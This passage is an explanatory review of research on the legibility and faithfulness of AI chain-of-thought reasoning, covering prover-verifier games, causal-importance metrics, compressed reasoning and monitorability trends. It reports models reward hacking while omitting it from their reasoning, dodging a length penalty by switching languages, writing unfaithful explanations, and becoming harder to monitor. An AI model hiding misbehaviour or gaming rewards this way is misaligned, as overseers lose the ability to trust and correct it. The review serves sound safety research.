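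With the game, people judged solutions faster and more accurately from round to round. By the end, the helpful solutions were as easy to judge as those the model wrote before training. But the prover gained only half as much accuracy as the one trained for correctness alone. Kirchner and colleagues call this gap a "legibility tax". *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) reports the final accuracies as 60% with the game and 80% without it.

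The 45-second time limit makes it hard to separate readability from length, since a clear solution that takes a minute to read would also do badly. Training for correctness alone made the solutions both longer and harder to follow, so compactness and readability didn't conflict here.

The result also depended on the verifier's size. With a verifier one ten-thousandth the prover's size, training became unstable and produced filler such as "Let us introduce some useful notations to explain about some useful labels". A verifier as large as the prover led to solutions that were accurate but hard to read. Kirchner and colleagues can't rule out that other training settings would have fixed both problems. But they suspect that a very weak verifier can't check the work at all, and that a sneaky prover can easily predict the mistakes of a verifier much like itself.

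Even a verifier of suitable size can learn to judge solutions by their style instead of their mathematics. This became possible when the researchers used a reward that put correctness ahead of being convincing, because the helpful and sneaky solutions soon differed in style. With the reward they preferred, the two kinds of solution were easy to tell apart in early rounds but not in later ones.

This experiment measured a loss in capability and did not test faithfulness. Kirchner and colleagues define a legible solution as one whose correctness a reader can check, regardless of how the model found it. They say they may have overestimated the loss, because the prover's working also had to serve as its proof. They suggest that one model could solve the problem and another could rewrite the first model's working for people.

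### Separating solving from explaining

Kim and Lee tried this with small open models. They trained a solver, based on Llama-2-7B, only to answer maths problems correctly. They then trained a second copy of the base model, the translator, to turn the solver's working into a solution that a smaller verifier could check, without changing the final answer. A sneaky translator again wrote convincing wrong solutions. The table shows accuracy on 1,024 test problems.

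| Model | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Base model before training | 9.6% |
| Solver trained only for correct answers | 57.0% |
| Solver followed by translator | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover-verifier game | 22.3% |

The ordinary game achieved only about a quarter of the solver's gain, so the legibility tax was larger than in OpenAI's experiment. Adding a translator removed almost all of the tax, but the comparison was unequal. The translator could read a complete solution before it wrote anything, while the prover in the ordinary game had no room for private working. Kim and Lee acknowledge that this difference may have been another main cause of the tax.

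The translator kept the solver's answer in 99.8% of cases, so its accuracy could hardly differ from the solver's. Kim and Lee report that the solutions generally became shorter and more structured during training, but they did no tests with people, so it is unclear whether the translator's text was easier for readers to check.

They call the translator "faithful" when its final answer matches the solver's, which is a form of behavioural faithfulness. The reward doesn't require the translator's steps to match the solver's. If the solver guessed or used an unreliable shortcut, the translator could still write a clean proof of the same result. That proof is enough for someone who only wants to check the answer, but it could mislead someone who wants to predict where the solver will fail, as with Claude's story about carrying the one. Separating solving from translating can therefore prevent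 the loss of capability while leaving the loss of faithfulness unmeasured.

### Does the answer depend on the reasoning?

Developers train many reasoning models with reinforcement learning that rewards only a correct final answer. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) used two measures to test how this affects the written reasoning.

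The causal importance of reasoning measures how much the model's answer depends on the text. The researchers cut the reasoning off after each token and force the model to answer at once. If the full reasoning has T tokens, the score is

CIR = (1/T) Σ JS(p_k, p_T)

where p_k is the probability that the model gives its final answer after reading k tokens of its own reasoning, and p_T is the same probability after all of them. JS is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is zero when the two probabilities are equal and grows as they move apart. Suppose a model is undecided between "yes" and "no" until the last token of its reasoning and then becomes certain. Its score is about 0.31 bits. If it becomes certain after a tenth of the text, its score is 0.03, and if it was certain before it wrote anything, the score is zero.

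Sufficiency of reasoning, which is unrelated to the sufficiency scores for input features, measures whether the text makes sense by itself. The researchers delete the answer from the reasoning and ask another language model, GPT-4o-mini, to work it out twice, once with the original question and once without it. The reasoning passes if the two answers agree. The test is lenient because reasoning can pass even if it leaves out some steps.

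Researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, on 40 kinds of reasoning puzzle. Causal importance fell on 19 kinds and sufficiency fell on 17. Causal importance ended below 0.1 on 18 kinds. Both scores rose reliably only where training raised accuracy by more than 50 percentage points. On matrix puzzles, accuracy could improve while the reasoning shrank to a vague plan with no intermediate results.

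The model probably didn't need the written reasoning for many of these puzzles. Where both scores ended low, a model trained to answer directly did about as well as one trained to reason first. The reasoning may then have been a justification after the fact. This doesn't make it false, but a reader can't assume that a flaw in it would have changed the answer.

A low score can also have a harmless cause. If a model reaches its answer halfway through the text and spends the rest checking it, the score is about half what it would have been without the check.

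Yu and colleagues then added rewards for causal importance and sufficiency to the usual reward for a correct answer. Both scores improved, and accuracy stayed the same as with the usual reward alone. A short period of supervised training on good examples also helped. On these tasks, more faithful and readable reasoning apparently did not reduce capability, and the decline arose because the original reward gave no credit for such reasoning. The two added rewards also complement each other. A reward for causal importance alone could encourage a private code like those in some natural language autoencoders, but the outside model in the sufficiency test couldn't use such a code. All of this evidence comes from small models and automated readers, though. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) is more optimistic about the same kind of training and describes reasoning that becomes easier to monitor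 without any special reward.

A model's reasoning can influence its answer and still omit other causes of that answer. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) tested this with prompts that began with easy multiple-choice questions, each with a black square next to the correct option. The test question then had a square next to one of its options. If the square led a model to change its answer, a faithful explanation would mention the square. Three reasoning models mentioned it in 17%, 25% and 35% of these cases, compared with 3% for the best model without reasoning training.

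### What does shorter reasoning leave out?

Long reasoning takes time and money to generate, so developers try to shorten it. Some of it can be cut without reducing accuracy. For *SEER* (2025), researchers asked models to reason as concisely as possible. On programming problems, this shortened one model's reasoning by more than half, though most models' reasoning shrank much less. In several cases accuracy stayed the same or improved.

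*Abstract What Varies, Reuse Longer Patterns* (2026), which presents another compression method, cautions that accurate answers don't show whether the reasoning is still faithful, and that shorter reasoning can be harder to audit if it loses context or intermediate steps. The puzzle experiments are consistent with this concern, because reasoning that grew longer during training tended to score better on both causal importance and sufficiency. But this is only a correlation, and it may arise because harder puzzles require both more text and more reliance on it.

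The most direct test is *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026), which compares three ways of training for shorter reasoning on three models. It measures faithfulness through simulatability, and separately measures how useful the reasoning is to an outside monitor. As its title says, shortening did not always do harm. Two earlier experiments that it reviews tested only the value to a monitor, each with a single penalty on length:

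- One used a penalty on the number of words. It had no consistent effect, but models learned to avoid the penalty by reasoning in Chinese, presumably because Chinese doesn't put spaces between words.
- The other used toy tasks and penalised only reasoning above a fixed length. This did make the reasoning less useful to a monitor.

The switch to Chinese shows how a poorly chosen measure of compactness can make text harder to read. The text may have carried as much information as before, and it probably wasn't much shorter, but someone who reads only English could no longer understand it.

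Shortening a model's reasoning can also cause problems other than lower accuracy or faithfulness. *Shorter, but Still Trustworthy?* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that it often made models less safe, more likely to invent facts, or less reliable in some languages, and that the pattern varied between methods. A training variant designed to protect these qualities shortened reasoning by 19.3% and did much less damage. The study measured how the models behaved and didn't test whether their reasoning was faithful to their computation.

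Some of the harm to readers seems to be reversible. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe an extra stage of training that rewards reasoning for its mutual information with the model's own output. One of the models they tested had become harder to monitor after its reasoning was compressed, and this training made it easier to monitor again. The training also helped monitoring programs predict unsafe answers from the reasoning of models that had not been degraded. The reward can't guarantee readability, though, because scrambling the reasoning reversibly would leave the mutual information unchanged.

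### Rewarding what the reasoning says

Developers could also try to improve a model's reasoning by rewarding or penalising its content, but the model may then change the text without changing its behaviour. Google's safety card for its model Gemini 4 Argon, quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026), reports a small training run in which the reasoning was visible to the reward system. The researchers looked for reward hacking, earning a reward in a way the developers didn't intend.

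Signs of hacking in the model's solutions increased by 26% during the run, while words related to hacking became 61% less common in its reasoning. The share of hacks that the reasoning left out rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end. In a similar run where the reward system had no access to the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. The comparison suggests that giving the reward system access to the reasoning caused the omissions, making the reasoning less faithful even though it could remain readable throughout.

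Letting the program that scores a model's work see its reasoning may not be enough to cause this problem. OpenAI discovered that this had happened by accident in some of its training runs. It presented evidence that the reasoning hadn't become less useful for monitoring as a result, and Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* mostly agreed with the analysis. The effect may depend on how strongly the reward responds to what the model writes.

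### Reasoning without visible steps

These methods of improving written reasoning matter less if models can solve hard problems without it. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, reports that several properties that make it possible to oversee models are weakening. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the institute expected.

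One of its tests used maths problems that models had to answer without writing any working. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, whereas the hardest problems earlier models could solve this way would take about 6 minutes.

Ordinary progress in language modelling seems to be one reason models get better at reasoning without written steps. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that this ability is stronger in models whose base model has lower perplexity, a measure that falls as a model gets better at predicting text. Some changes in architecture also strengthen it. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (2026), by the pseudonymous writer draganover, collects further evidence for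 the link with perplexity and mentions reports that GPT-6 Astra is a "looped" model. A looped model passes its internal state through the same layers several times, so it can do more steps of computation before it writes the next token.

This trend could make readable reasoning less harmful to capability but more likely to be unfaithful. A model that needs its text as working memory may lose accuracy when it has to write for a human reader. If it can solve the problem internally, its answer doesn't depend on the text, so it can write whatever the reader finds clear with little loss of accuracy. The puzzles that Qwen2.5-3B could solve without reasoning are a small example. To make such a model's text faithful, developers would have to make the model rely on it or find another way to check it against the internal computation.

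Longer reasoning may reveal things that shorter reasoning would not. When AISI asked models to leave specified content out of their reasoning, recent models did this better than earlier ones but still had difficulty keeping it out over tens of thousands of words.

The maths test measures capability, and a model that can solve a problem without writing out its reasoning may still give an honest account when it does write. OpenAI calls its own measures imperfect proxies for this reason. But there is some direct evidence about what GPT-6 Astra writes. OpenAI reports in the model's system card, quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, that when the model misbehaves, its reasoning reveals less about the misbehaviour than earlier models' reasoning did.
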